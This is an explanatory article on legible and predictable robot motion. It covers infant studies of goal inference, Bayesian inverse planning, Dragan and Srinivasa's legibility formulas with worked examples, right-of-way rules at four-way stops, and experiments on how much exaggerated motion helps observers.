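# Legibility in robots and self-driving cars: giving up some efficiency so that people can read the machine's intentions

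## How people read intentions from movement

In robotics, behaviour is legible when an observer can quickly and confidently infer the machine's true intent from it, such as which object a robot arm will pick up or whether a car will go or wait. Engineers usually plan for efficient movement, with short paths and no needless stops, but efficient movement is often ambiguous. A designer can make a machine easier to read by having it take a longer path or brake earlier than it needs to. How much that helps depends on how people infer intentions from movement, which psychologists were studying well before roboticists were.

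Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use the running example of a robot and a person clearing a table together. The robot reaches for a green object that is close to a red one. For much of its length, a straight path to the green object is almost a straight path to the red one too, so the person can't tell which object to leave for the robot until its hand has travelled some way.

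When two cars on crossing streets reach a four-way stop at almost the same moment, each driver wants to know whether the other will go or wait. Every approach has a stop sign, so both cars have to stop either way, and neither driver can learn much from the braking alone.

### The principle of rational action

People in both scenes assume that an actor does not make extra effort without a reason. Developmental psychologists call this the principle of rational action. According to the principle, as Gergely describes it in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, actions serve to bring about goals, and an actor uses the most efficient means its situation allows. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, proposed that one-year-olds already interpret behaviour this way and can do so without attributing thoughts or desires to the actor.

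The evidence comes largely from studies of how long infants look at different events. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), by Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and Bíró, reports an experiment in which infants watched an animation of a small circle jumping over a rectangular obstacle to reach a large circle. The animation was repeated until they lost interest, and then they saw two versions without the obstacle. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise, even though they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. A control group had first watched the same jump with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. Those infants looked equally long at both versions, because they had never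 seen the circle take an efficient route and so had no particular expectation about how it would travel.

An observer who knows any two of the action, the goal and the constraints can infer the third. Gergely describes a follow-up in which a large ball trailed a small one, had to go around a gap too narrow for it, and left the screen before reaching anything. Infants could make sense of the detour only by inferring that the large ball was chasing the small one. One-year-olds who see a jump but cannot see what lies beneath it will infer a hidden barrier. Likewise, a person who sees a robot arm curve around nothing may well start looking for an obstacle.

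Infants judge the efficiency of an action by more than the length of its path. Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, report that infants expect an action to take fewer steps rather than more, and that they do not always favour a short route if it means squeezing through a narrow opening. Infants expect efficiency from robots, balls, plain boxes and shapes on a screen as well as from people. Until they know what a human body can do, they may wrongly expect a person to make an impossible movement because it looks the most efficient.

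According to Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, an observer can infer a goal from an action or predict an action from a known goal. The evidence alone is not enough for either inference. Someone who pours water from a bottle into a cup, for example, may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle or measure the water. Vision involves the same difficulty, since many arrangements of objects could produce the same flat image. The visual system therefore relies on assumptions, such as that light comes from above. Similarly, people watching an action assume that it is an efficient way to reach its goal. If that assumption is false, the inference goes wrong.

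People can also infer an intention by recalling what an action usually leads to, or by imagining what goal they would have if they were doing it themselves. Csibra and Gergely point out that recall fails when the action is new, and that imagination fails when the actor's body is unlike the observer's. Both methods are likely to fail when a robot is in someone's kitchen for the first time. Reasoning about efficiency still works there, provided that the observer knows enough about what the robot can and cannot do.

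### Inverse planning

Planning starts with a goal and finds an efficient way to reach it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people who watch an action run this process backwards, asking which goal would make the observed movement efficient. The proposal uses Bayes' rule to make the principle of rational action quantitative. The probability an observer assigns to a goal after seeing a movement is proportional to how likely the goal seemed beforehand, multiplied by how probable the movement would be if that were the true goal.

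To test this, the researchers showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the model, each step carried a penalty proportional to its length, standing still carried the same penalty as a step, and the dot usually, though not always, took the route to its goal with the lowest total penalty.

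The most informative mazes had a wall with a gap in it. A dot heading for B, in the lower right corner, could have taken a shortcut through the gap. When it went around the wall instead, participants judged B less likely well before the dot had turned towards any goal, because it had not taken the shortcut. When the wall was solid, they judged A and B about equally likely after the same movement.

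Across all 99 animations, the best version of the inverse planning model, which allows the dot to change its goal occasionally, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. A simple rule that guesses whichever goal the dot has just moved towards scored 0.96. The two make the same prediction in most of the mazes, but they differ where the latest move is ambiguous and the earlier path is not. There, participants' ratings were closer to inverse planning. They rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of the route already taken, while under the simple rule the two were equally likely. So people do use the whole path, but in easy scenes they could judge the goal almost as well from the current heading alone.

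The version of the model with a single fixed goal did much worse, at 0.82, because it treated every change of direction as noise. Participants quickly dropped an earlier conclusion when the dot turned clearly towards another goal.

### The cost function

To plan with an observer in mind, a robot's software needs a numerical measure of how efficient each possible movement looks to that observer. Dragan and Srinivasa use a cost function, which assigns lower numbers to movements the observer would consider more efficient. In robotics, a cost function usually describes what the engineer wants the machine to minimise, but theirs describes what the observer expects it to minimise, and the two can differ. If people expect a hand to move directly to what it will grasp, then path length is a reasonable cost, even where a curved path would be easier on the joints.

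An observer who expected only the single cheapest path would have to regard every wobble as impossible. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore assume that costlier movements are possible but exponentially less probable:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C[ξ])

where ξ is a movement and C[ξ] is its cost. Each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. A path slightly off the best one is nearly as probable as the best one, while a long detour is very improbable.

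If we apply Bayes' rule to this and count only the lowest-effort way of finishing each movement, the observer can judge each object by how far out of its way the hand has gone if that object is the goal. This detour is the effort spent so far, plus the least effort needed to reach the object from the hand's current position, minus the least effort needed to reach it from the start. The observer's belief that the object is the goal falls exponentially as the detour grows.

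In this example with invented numbers, the observer starts with no preference between the two objects. Early in a straight reach for the green one, the detour might be 0 for green and 0.2 for red, which gives green a probability of about 55%. If the hand swings wide of the red object, the detours might be 0.3 and 2.3, which raises green's probability to about 88%, although the hand has taken a worse path to it. An inefficient movement can be more informative because the probability depends only on the difference between the detours.

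Recent work still uses the exponential assumption. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, applied it to scenes with jointed bodies and blocks that can topple, with the energy of the movement as the cost. Sixty people watched someone's first action on a pile of blocks and judged which of two structures the person meant to build, or saw the finished structure and judged which action had come first. The model's outputs correlated with their judgments at 0.88, and a version without gravity did significantly worse. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses much the same comparison for plans made of discrete steps, setting the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions against the cost of the best plan overall.

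The formula is much more settled than what goes into the cost. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) found that a model fitted people's judgments best when it counted both physical effort and costs that depend on the relationship between two people. Observers may not even agree on the physical costs of a robot's movements. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without technical backgrounds how they expected HERB, a two-armed robot, to reach for one of two objects, and got five different answers. One thought the hand was too big and would come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected the arm to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to push against the other object as a prop. All five were reasoning about efficiency, but they had different ideas of what HERB could do.

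### What the law settles at a four-way stop

Drivers have an advantage over people who watch robot arms because they can base some of their expectations on traffic law. Under the Utah Code's *Right-of-Way* provisions, a driver at a stop sign must stop and then yield to any vehicle in the intersection or close enough to be an immediate hazard. If vehicles from different roads arrive at an all-way stop at "approximately the same time", the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. A driver turning left yields to oncoming traffic that is dangerously close. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* gives the rule most drivers know, that the first to arrive goes first and a tie goes to the vehicle on the right. In most US jurisdictions, according to a summary by EPFL, the Swiss technical university, two cars that face each other may go together if both are going straight. Otherwise,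 a car going straight has priority over one that is turning, and a right turn has priority over a left turn.

The law doesn't define precisely what counts as a tie. Utah's rule applies to cars that arrive at "approximately" the same time. California's vehicle code, as published by FindLaw, uses "at the same time" and gives no tolerance. Neither provision gives a figure in seconds. Suppose the driver on the left believes she stopped half a second before the car on her right, which would make it her turn. If the other driver thinks they tied, he will believe it is his turn because he is on the right. Both are obeying the law as they see it, and they will either start together or both wait. When four cars arrive at once, the rule can't settle who goes first, because each car has another on its right.

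Movement can break the deadlock. A driver who means to wait has little reason to creep forward, so others can infer that the driver of a creeping car is probably about to go. According to Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook*, the official guide in that Canadian province, drivers who have stopped and yielded to pedestrians should roll slowly forward to show that they intend to proceed.

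When a car rolls forward to start crossing, it communicates implicitly, meaning that the movement that does the task also carries information. Braking early for a pedestrian is implicit communication too, since the car has to slow down anyway. An explicit signal is a light, text, sound or gesture used only to communicate. A headlight flash, for example, isn't part of the driving itself, and the other driver has to know what it means.

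Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, distinguishes reading an action as directed at a goal from reading it as referring to something. The efficiency principle belongs to the first kind of reading. The distinction is not sharp, because wasted effort can itself look like a message. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* starts from the hypothesis that conspicuously inefficient behaviour signals social bonds when others copy it.

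### "Legible" before 2013

Roboticists were using "legible", a word normally applied to handwriting or print, before anyone had tied it to this kind of inference. Dragan and Srinivasa trace the word's use in robotics. Alami and colleagues (2006) used it for motion that lets people understand a robot's intentions, Beetz and colleagues (2010) for motion that lets people recognise them, and Lichtenthäler and colleagues (2011) for motion that lets people infer them. Kruse and colleagues (2012) added that the robot should indicate the goal it will reach. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch (2013) required legible motion both to express intent and to match what the observer expects.

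Most methods of the time pursued goals related to legibility. Beetz and colleagues had the robot learn from human demonstrations so that it moved in ways people would expect. Others kept the robot where people could see it, or borrowed techniques such as anticipation from film animators. Much of this work rested on the assumption that a robot that moves as expected will automatically make its intentions clear. The assumption holds when there is one object on the table, because only one goal explains the movement. When two objects are side by side, an observer who knows the goal would expect a straight reach, but one who doesn't know it still cannot tell which object the hand is going for.

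## Legibility and predictability: two properties that can conflict

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines motion as legible if an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal, such as which object it is reaching for, can quickly and confidently infer the correct one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

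Legibility and predictability correspond to the two inferences that Csibra and Gergely described. Legibility involves inferring a goal from an action, as when a person sees someone pour beans into a grinder and infers that they want coffee. Predictability involves the reverse inference, as when a person who knows that someone wants coffee expects them to pour beans into the grinder.

Dragan and Srinivasa compare the two properties to two kinds of handwriting. People write carefully when they want someone else to read their writing, but in a private diary they write out of habit, with as little effort as they can. A friend who opened the diary would expect this scrawl, so it is predictable even though it is hard to read. Careful lettering would be easier to read, but it would surprise the friend.

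Motion that is efficient by the measure a robot's planning software uses can still be unpredictable to people. *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan's doctoral thesis, starts from two weaker properties, which motion can have without being predictable. Functional motion reaches the goal without hitting anything. Planners that search at random are good at producing it, but they may return a different path every time. Consistent motion changes only slightly when the task changes slightly, and a planner can achieve this by minimising a cost.

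### The formulas

The predictability score of a movement ξ is exp(−C[ξ]), where the cost function C measures how inefficient the observer considers the movement. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is highest for the movement the observer considers most efficient.

Dragan's thesis derives the exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose an observer has a rough idea of the average cost of the robot's movements and no other opinion about them. The principle is to choose, from the many probability distributions with that average, the one that assumes the least beyond it, which is the exponential distribution.

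Legibility needs a formula for the observer's belief about the goal partway through a movement:

P(G | path so far) ∝ [exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- G is one of the possible goals, and P(G | path so far) is its posterior, the probability the observer gives it after seeing the movement up to now.
- ∝ means "proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every goal and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
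- S is the starting position and Q is the hand's current position.
- C(path so far) is the cost of the movement from S to Q.
- V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of getting from S to G.
- P(G) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before anything moved.

Together, the three costs make up the detour for that goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa derive the formula from the share of the probability on all paths from S to G that belongs to paths beginning with the piece already seen. There are infinitely many such paths, so they use Laplace's method, a standard approximation that replaces the sum over all paths with a term for the lowest-cost path. When the cost is quadratic, as squared speed is, the remaining factors are the same for every goal and cancel. For other costs, the formula is a rougher approximation.

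The legibility score summarises the whole movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the true goal, t is time, and f(t) sets how much each moment counts. The integral adds up the true goal's weighted probability over the movement, and dividing by the total weight turns the sum into an average between 0 and 1. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The first quarter of the movement then carries about 44% of the weight and the last quarter about 6%, so a movement that becomes clear only at the end gets a low score.

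*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses both formulas, with T − t as the weight and path length as the cost. The choice of weight is a convention, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* mentions weighting the early steps more heavily as one of several possible averages.

### A worked example

Suppose a hand starts at (0, 0), where the first number is the position from left to right and the second is the distance forward. Its true goal is at (1, 4) and a rival object is at (−1, 4), both 4.12 units from the start. The observer initially thinks the two objects are equally likely to be the goal, and judges a path's efficiency by its length.

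On the straight path, the hand passes through (0.5, 2). It has travelled 2.06 units and has 2.06 to go, so the detour for the true goal is 0. The rival goal is 2.50 units away, so its detour is 2.06 + 2.50 − 4.12 = 0.44. The true goal's probability is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.44)), or about 0.61.

Now suppose the hand goes first to (1.5, 2), well to the right, and from there to the true goal.

| | Straight path | Bent path |
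|---|---|---|
| Position of the hand | (0.5, 2) | (1.5, 2) |
| Length so far | 2.06 | 2.50 |
| Distance left to the true goal | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Distance left to the rival | 2.50 | 3.20 |
| Detour for the true goal | 0 | 0.44 |
| Detour for the rival | 0.44 | 1.58 |
| Probability of the true goal | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Length of the whole path | 4.12 | 4.56 |
| Legibility score at constant speed | 0.58 | 0.64 |

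The bent path is more legible because it raises the true goal's probability from 0.61 to 0.76, but it makes the whole movement about 11% longer. It is also less predictable, because to an observer who already knows the goal, it is only about 65% as probable as the straight path.

How much bending the path helps depends on how strictly the observer expects efficiency. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) represents this strictness with a "rationality coefficient", β, which multiplies the cost. The table uses β = 1. At β = 5, the observer assigns the true goal a probability of 0.90 from the straight path and more than 0.99 from the bent path. As β approaches 0, both probabilities approach 0.5, because an observer who expects no efficiency learns nothing from either path. Bending the path therefore helps most when the observer expects a moderate degree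 of efficiency.

At β = 1, the formula still gives the rival a probability of 12% when the hand arrives at the true goal, although a real observer who saw the hand close around the green object would have no doubt. The objects are only 2 units apart, so the rival can never be more than 2 units farther from the hand than the true goal is, and under this cost that difference isn't enough for certainty.

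### Why the cost so far cancels

The length already travelled is part of the detour for both objects, so the factor exp(−C(path so far)) cancels when we divide the true goal's posterior by the rival's. In the example, the starting distances and the priors are also equal, so the ratio depends only on the difference between the remaining distances. This difference is 2.50 − 2.06 = 0.44 on the straight path and 3.20 − 2.06 = 1.14 on the bent one, which gives posteriors of 0.61 and 0.76 for the true goal.

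Masters and Sardina proved in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that, for path planning in general, goal probabilities of this kind depend only on where the agent started and where it is now. The extra length of a bent path counts equally against both objects, so it isn't evidence for either. The observer's belief changes because the hand is now in a place that suits one object much better than the other.

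The cancellation makes the formula quick to compute, but it also means the result doesn't depend on how the hand reached its current position. If the hand had lunged at the rival and then come back to (0.5, 2), the formula would still give the true goal a probability of 0.61, though a person who had just watched the lunge might well be less sure. The legibility score does penalise the lunge, because it averages over every moment, including the ones when the hand was near the rival.

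A related weakness matters more for legible robots, because they are inefficient on purpose. Masters and Sardina show in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* that leading methods of cost-based inference give counter-intuitive results when the observed agent is even slightly inefficient.

The cancellation requires the same cost function for every goal, but Dragan's thesis allows a different one for each. For example, an observer might expect a robot to move slowly towards a full glass and briskly towards a sponge. A slow start would then have a low cost if the goal is the glass and a high cost if it is the sponge, so the cost so far would be evidence about the goal.

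### Where exaggeration comes from

*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) introduced a method for finding legible paths automatically. The program starts with the most predictable path, stored as a series of points. It calculates how moving each point slightly would change the legibility score, shifts the points in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. The start and end stay fixed, and each shift spreads to the neighbouring points, so the path bends smoothly.

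In the worked example, moving the hand to the right raises the score. At first, a step to the right brings the hand closer to the true goal and farther from the rival. Once the hand is level with the true goal, another step to the right takes it farther from both, but the distance to the rival grows faster, so the true goal's probability keeps rising. The hand therefore swings out past its target and then comes back.

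Animators call this exaggeration, and it is one of Disney's twelve principles of animation. Dragan and Srinivasa programmed only a cost function, a set of goals and a score to maximise, and the swing follows from those. The score puts no limit on the exaggeration, so they also cap the path's cost.

The optimised path bends farther when the objects are closer together, and it bends earlier or later depending on which moments the weighting emphasises. If there is an obstacle on the side of the true goal away from the rival object, the path goes closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, because swinging that way distinguishes the true goal from the rival. An exaggerated reach can therefore look less careful than an ordinary one.

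Swinging the hand to one side does not help when the true goal is in the middle, because moving away from one neighbouring object brings the hand closer to the other. Suppose there are objects at (−1, 4), (0, 4) and (1, 4) and the hand is reaching for the second. On the straight path, at (0, 2), the middle object has a probability of about 0.36 of being the goal, barely better than a guess among three. If the hand swings right to (1, 2), the middle object's probability falls to about 0.33 and the right-hand object becomes the most likely goal at 0.47. The straight path is the most legible one available, even though it isn't very legible.

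### When the two properties coincide

For the middle goal, the most legible path is also the most predictable, but it is still ambiguous. More often, the two properties agree because the efficient path already reveals the goal, as when there is only one object on the table.

Distance and direction can have the same effect. If we move the rival in the worked example to (−1, −4), directly behind the hand, the true goal has a probability of about 0.984 at (0.5, 2) on the straight path. The bent path raises this to 0.988 but is still 11% longer. It is slightly more legible, but the gain is too small to justify the extra length.

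Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, call a scene ambiguous if, on the efficient path, the true goal's probability exceeds some rival goal's by less than a chosen threshold. Their software approximates this test by checking whether a rival lies inside an ellipse covering the region between the robot and its goal. If one does, the robot makes an expressive movement. Otherwise, it takes the efficient path.

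An observer can know a robot's goal and still be unable to tell what it will do next. For example, a person cooking with a household robot may know that it is going to slice the vegetables but not in which order. Fisac and colleagues define a plan's t-predictability as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions correctly infers the remaining ones. When t = 0, this is ordinary predictability.

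The robots had to visit five or six targets on a screen. In one layout, the shortest route begins with target 5, which leaves the order of targets 1, 2 and 3 unclear. A robot that begins with target 1 takes a longer route, but people can then guess that 2, 3, 4 and 5 will follow. In an online experiment with 200 participants after exclusions, people predicted the remaining order significantly better when the robot planned its route to make that order easier to guess. The model's estimates of how often they would succeed correlated with their actual success at 0.87. So even when people know the goal, a robot can make the rest of its plan easier to predict by starting with an action they would not have expected.

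### The founding experiment

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested whether legibility and predictability conflict for real observers as well as in the formulas. They recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants watched videos of a point moving across a screen, the two-armed robot HERB, or a human. In each video, the character reached for one of two objects that were close together. Each character had a direct reach, which scored higher on predictability, and a reach that swung to the right, which scored higher on legibility.

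The researchers tried to make the path the only difference between the two reaches. For HERB, they kept the timing, elbow position and finger movements the same. They cropped out the human's head so that nobody could follow the person's gaze.

Separate groups judged the two properties. For predictability, participants learned the goal, imagined how the character would reach it and drew that path. They then watched both reaches and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched their expectation. For legibility, participants saw only one reach and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored 0, and right answers scored higher the earlier they came.

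On average, participants rated the direct reach 0.8 points closer to what they expected. The swinging reach scored higher on legibility, averaging 6.75 against 5.73 for the direct reach. Random guesses at random times would have averaged 2.5. Both differences between the reaches were statistically significant.

Both effects were small. In each case, the choice of reach accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers (η² = .02). This may be partly because the reaches were not very different. HERB's two reaches had legibility scores of 0.67 and 0.63 by the researchers' formula, so a large difference between the groups would have been surprising.

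The results also differed between the characters. The legibility advantage was clear for the point and for HERB but weaker for the human, whose viewers answered accurately but late. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity lowers their confidence. The direct reach was clearly more predictable for the point. Dragan and Srinivasa report the same for the human, but with a p-value of 0.28, which is not significant unless it is a misprint. Contrary to their prediction, people found HERB's swinging reach at least as close to what they expected as the direct one.

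### What HERB's result does to the theory

The drawings show what went wrong. People mostly drew straight lines for the point and the human, but for HERB, some drew straight lines and others drew curves that resembled the swinging reach.

This result led Dragan and Srinivasa to question five more people about HERB. The five all gave different answers, including that HERB would be more careful than a human and that it would grasp the bottle from above.

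Dragan's thesis adds a second follow-up, in which 16 people first watched HERB make a direct reach in a different situation. About 70% then chose the direct reach as the one they expected, while the other 30% still chose the swinging reach. A single example may be enough to correct some misconceptions about an unfamiliar machine. But the sample was tiny, and it isn't surprising that most people who had just seen HERB reach directly expected it to do so again.

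This undermines the assumption that everyone expects a robot's hand to take the direct route, but not the definitions, which only fix what the two words mean. Every number in the formulas depends on the cost function, so the same reach can have different predictability scores for two observers with different cost functions. Predictability and legibility both depend on the observer as well as the movement, which is why later researchers have tried to learn what particular observers expect.

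The theory could also become impossible to refute. If a prediction fails, the theory's defenders can always say that observers had a different cost function in mind. The 2013 experiment avoided this because the researchers chose the cost function beforehand, and it turned out to be wrong for HERB's predictability. Future tests also need to choose the cost function beforehand, or measure people's expectations before showing them the movement.

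The legibility prediction may have held for HERB, even though the cost function behind it was wrong, because legibility depends on differences between goals, so an error that affects both objects equally cancels out. For example, an observer who thinks HERB's arm is clumsy will add roughly the same cost to a reach for either object. The predictability score uses the total cost of a single movement, so the same error changes it.

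Later work gives the legibility score mixed support. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), several studies have confirmed that legible motion conveys a robot's intent better. But most tests compare a method's own best path with one alternative. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022), Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano instead designed eight reaches by hand, without using any method's formula, and checked how well ten scores matched people's guesses. In their main test, 640 people watched videos of a robot arm that stopped 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through a reach, or at the end, and guessed which of three objects it was reaching for.

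Most of the scores, including the one from Dragan and Srinivasa, correlated only moderately with people's accuracy, at around 0.5. Even that figure overstates how well the scores measure legibility, because people generally guess better when they have seen more of a reach, and a score can match that trend without capturing what makes one path clearer than another.

In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated reaches from one of three angles, with each reach stopped halfway. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula wrongly ranked the straight reach as more legible. This is weak evidence against the formula because the test compared only two reaches. The viewing angle also affected how often people guessed correctly. The formula cannot account for this because it measures distances in the room, not in the observer's view.

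## What legibility costs, and when exaggeration stops helping

The bent path in the worked example is 11% longer than the straight one. Whether the extra length is worthwhile depends on who bears it and who benefits from knowing the goal sooner. Legibility has three drawbacks, which don't always increase together.

The machine's own cost is the time, distance and energy it uses, plus any clearance from obstacles it loses by exaggerating its motion. The cost function C measures a separate cost, the observer's surprise. The joint cost covers everyone involved, including the time people spend waiting for the machine, watching it or correcting it.

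Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, measured time and human effort on a real robot arm. Fifteen people used a game controller to steer the arm towards one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, while software predicted which box they wanted and helped to move the arm there. The users had to tell from the arm's movement whether the prediction was correct. If it was, they could let go of the controller and the arm would finish on its own. In half of the trials the software helped along the most direct route, and in the other half it chose movements that made it clearer which box it had predicted.

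The legible version took 11.13 seconds on average, 12% longer than the direct version's 9.91. Users' average input on the controller was 27% lower with the legible version, and they rated the arm's behaviour as much more intuitive (8.25 out of 10, against 5.08). Liu and colleagues conclude that people would rather have an 11-second reach with little effort than a 10-second reach that needs constant attention. The ratings support this, but nobody had to choose between saving a second and saving effort. The experiment also did not test what happens when the software is confident and wrong. Legible help would make such a mistake more obvious, but the arm takes more control as its confidence grows, so the user might also have to work harder to correct it.

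A designer can choose a different balance for each task. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a motion generator with a legibility setting that runs from deliberately ambiguous, through efficient, to highly legible. They suggest favouring efficiency when time is short. They tested the generator only in simulation, without human observers, so the results show that software can control the setting but not which setting people need.

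### The argument for deliberate inefficiency

The argument for making a machine less efficient on purpose has three premises:

1. The most efficient action is sometimes ambiguous.
2. Ambiguity delays the other party, or leads them to act on a wrong guess.
3. A small deviation from the efficient action removes much of the ambiguity.

If all three are true, the machine and the other party can do better together even though the machine does worse.

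Efficient movement can be very ambiguous. Before the trials with the real arm, Liu and colleagues had 20 people steer a dot across a screen towards one of two goals close together on the far side. The program paused halfway, and participants had to say which goal the software had inferred. When the software had helped along the direct route, they answered correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With moderately legible help, they were right 96% of the time. The researchers placed the goals close together on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often such ambiguity arises in ordinary tasks.

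A machine's ambiguity plausibly hinders other people, but researchers often assume this without measuring it. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of lane changes, starts from the premise that misread intentions waste right of way and make traffic less efficient. The best direct measurement of the delay caused by ambiguity comes from an experiment with robots and tea, described below.

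Even with all three premises, the pair gains only if the other party saves more than the machine loses. Suppose a robot fetches a cup while a person gathers what goes in it, and the order is complete when both have finished. These numbers are invented:

| | Direct reach | Legible reach |
|---|---|---|
| Robot finishes | 10 s | 11 s |
| Person can tell which cup it is | 6 s | 3 s |
| Order complete if the person's part takes 8 s | 14 s | 11 s |
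| Order complete if the person's part takes 2 s | 10 s | 11 s |

When the person has 8 seconds of work, the legible reach takes the robot 1 second longer, but the two finish the order 3 seconds sooner. When the person has only 2 seconds of work, the robot finishes after the person with either reach, so the slower reach delays the order. The person still learns the robot's goal 3 seconds earlier, but spends that time waiting at the end unless they have something else to do.

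In some situations, exaggerating the motion has no benefit. If nobody is watching, the robot gives up efficiency without informing anyone. If there is only one cup on the table, a direct reach is already unambiguous. And someone sitting nearby who has no part in the task may learn the goal sooner, but has no use for it.

### Why exaggeration needs a limit

If software maximises the legibility score, nothing in the score limits how much it exaggerates. Suppose the hand in the worked example goes even farther to the right before turning back towards the true goal. The third column below gives the probability of the true goal at the turning point, or halfway along the straight path, when the observer considers only the two objects. In the last two columns, the observer also considers a third possibility, that the robot is doing something else.

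| Path goes through | Total length | True goal, two possibilities | True goal, three possibilities | "Something else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), the straight path | 4.12 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| (1.5, 2) | 4.56 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| (3, 2) | 6.43 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| (10, 2) | 19.42 | 0.88 | less than 0.01 | more than 0.99 |

With two possible goals, a wider swing always scores higher, even when the path through (10, 2) is nearly five times as long as the straight one. Dragan and Srinivasa prove a stronger result for the cost function in their own examples, squared speed. With two goals, moving any point of the path farther in the direction from the rival goal to the true one always raises the score, however far out the point already is, so the path can become arbitrarily strange.

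The formula rescales the probabilities of the listed goals to add up to 1, so the observer in the model has to attribute even an absurd movement to one of the two objects. A real person, however, can conclude that the robot has broken down or isn't reaching for either object.

In the last two columns, "something else" has a fixed weight, equal to that of an object that would require a detour of 2 units, a number that is also invented. The length already travelled no longer cancels, because it lowers the weight of both objects but not of "something else". A moderate bend now works best. By the time the hand has swung out to (3, 2), the observer thinks the robot is probably doing something else.

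Dragan and Srinivasa don't add the third possibility to their formula. They restrict the software to paths whose cost is low enough for the formula to remain believable:

C[ξ] ≤ β

They call the set of allowed paths a trust region, and β is the highest cost a path may have. Fisac and colleagues use the same letter for their rationality coefficient, which is unrelated. In the table, a limit of 5 would allow the bend at (1.5, 2) but neither of the wider ones.

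The software improves the path in small steps as before, and while the cost is below β the limit has no effect. Once the path reaches the limit, the software removes from each step the part that would raise the cost further. The path can still change shape, for example by bending earlier, but it can't become any more costly. The effect is the same as subtracting a penalty from the score and maximising

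legibility(ξ) − λC[ξ]

where λ is the price of each unit of cost. A tighter limit corresponds to a higher price.

The same need arises when a plan is a list of separate actions rather than a curve through space. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* reports that a similar balancing term was necessary on standard planning problems, and that some problems left much less room for legibility than others.

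The trust region keeps the software from choosing movements that the observer model can't handle, but it doesn't improve the model. In her thesis, Dragan describes the trust region as an approximation to reasoning about the "something else" hypothesis, and notes that someone still has to tune β or have the robot learn it.

### Testing the trust region

To find out where exaggeration stops helping, Dragan and Srinivasa generated seven paths for a point moving across a screen towards one of two goals. One was the most predictable path, and the others were the most legible paths within limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people online and got 297 usable responses. Each person watched a 28-second video of one path and stopped it when they thought they knew the goal. Earlier correct answers scored higher, as in the founding experiment.

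The choice of limit accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, compared with about 2% for the choice of reach in the founding experiment. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable path, and the average score was highest at 40. Even at 320, the score was not significantly lower than at 40, although Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted that legibility would fall at some higher limit.

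The individual answers suggested that the scoring may have missed confusion partway through the video. With a very high limit, most people stopped the video near the beginning, while others waited until the end. A point that veers sharply to one side gives a strong early clue to its goal, then reveals the goal when it arrives.

The researchers therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people, using the predictable path and the paths with limits of 40 and 320. Everyone watched the first half of a path, guessed the goal, and rated their confidence in the guess from 1 to 7. They also rated how strongly they believed the point was heading for neither goal.

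Confidence, scored so that confident wrong answers counted against a path, was highest at 40 and lower at both extremes, and the three paths differed significantly (p = 0.03). Dragan and Srinivasa print a p-value of 0.45 for the follow-up comparison that found higher confidence at 40. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the test result they give with it corresponds to about 0.02. People believed much more strongly at 320 than at 40 that the point was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001), as we would expect if they were considering a third possibility.

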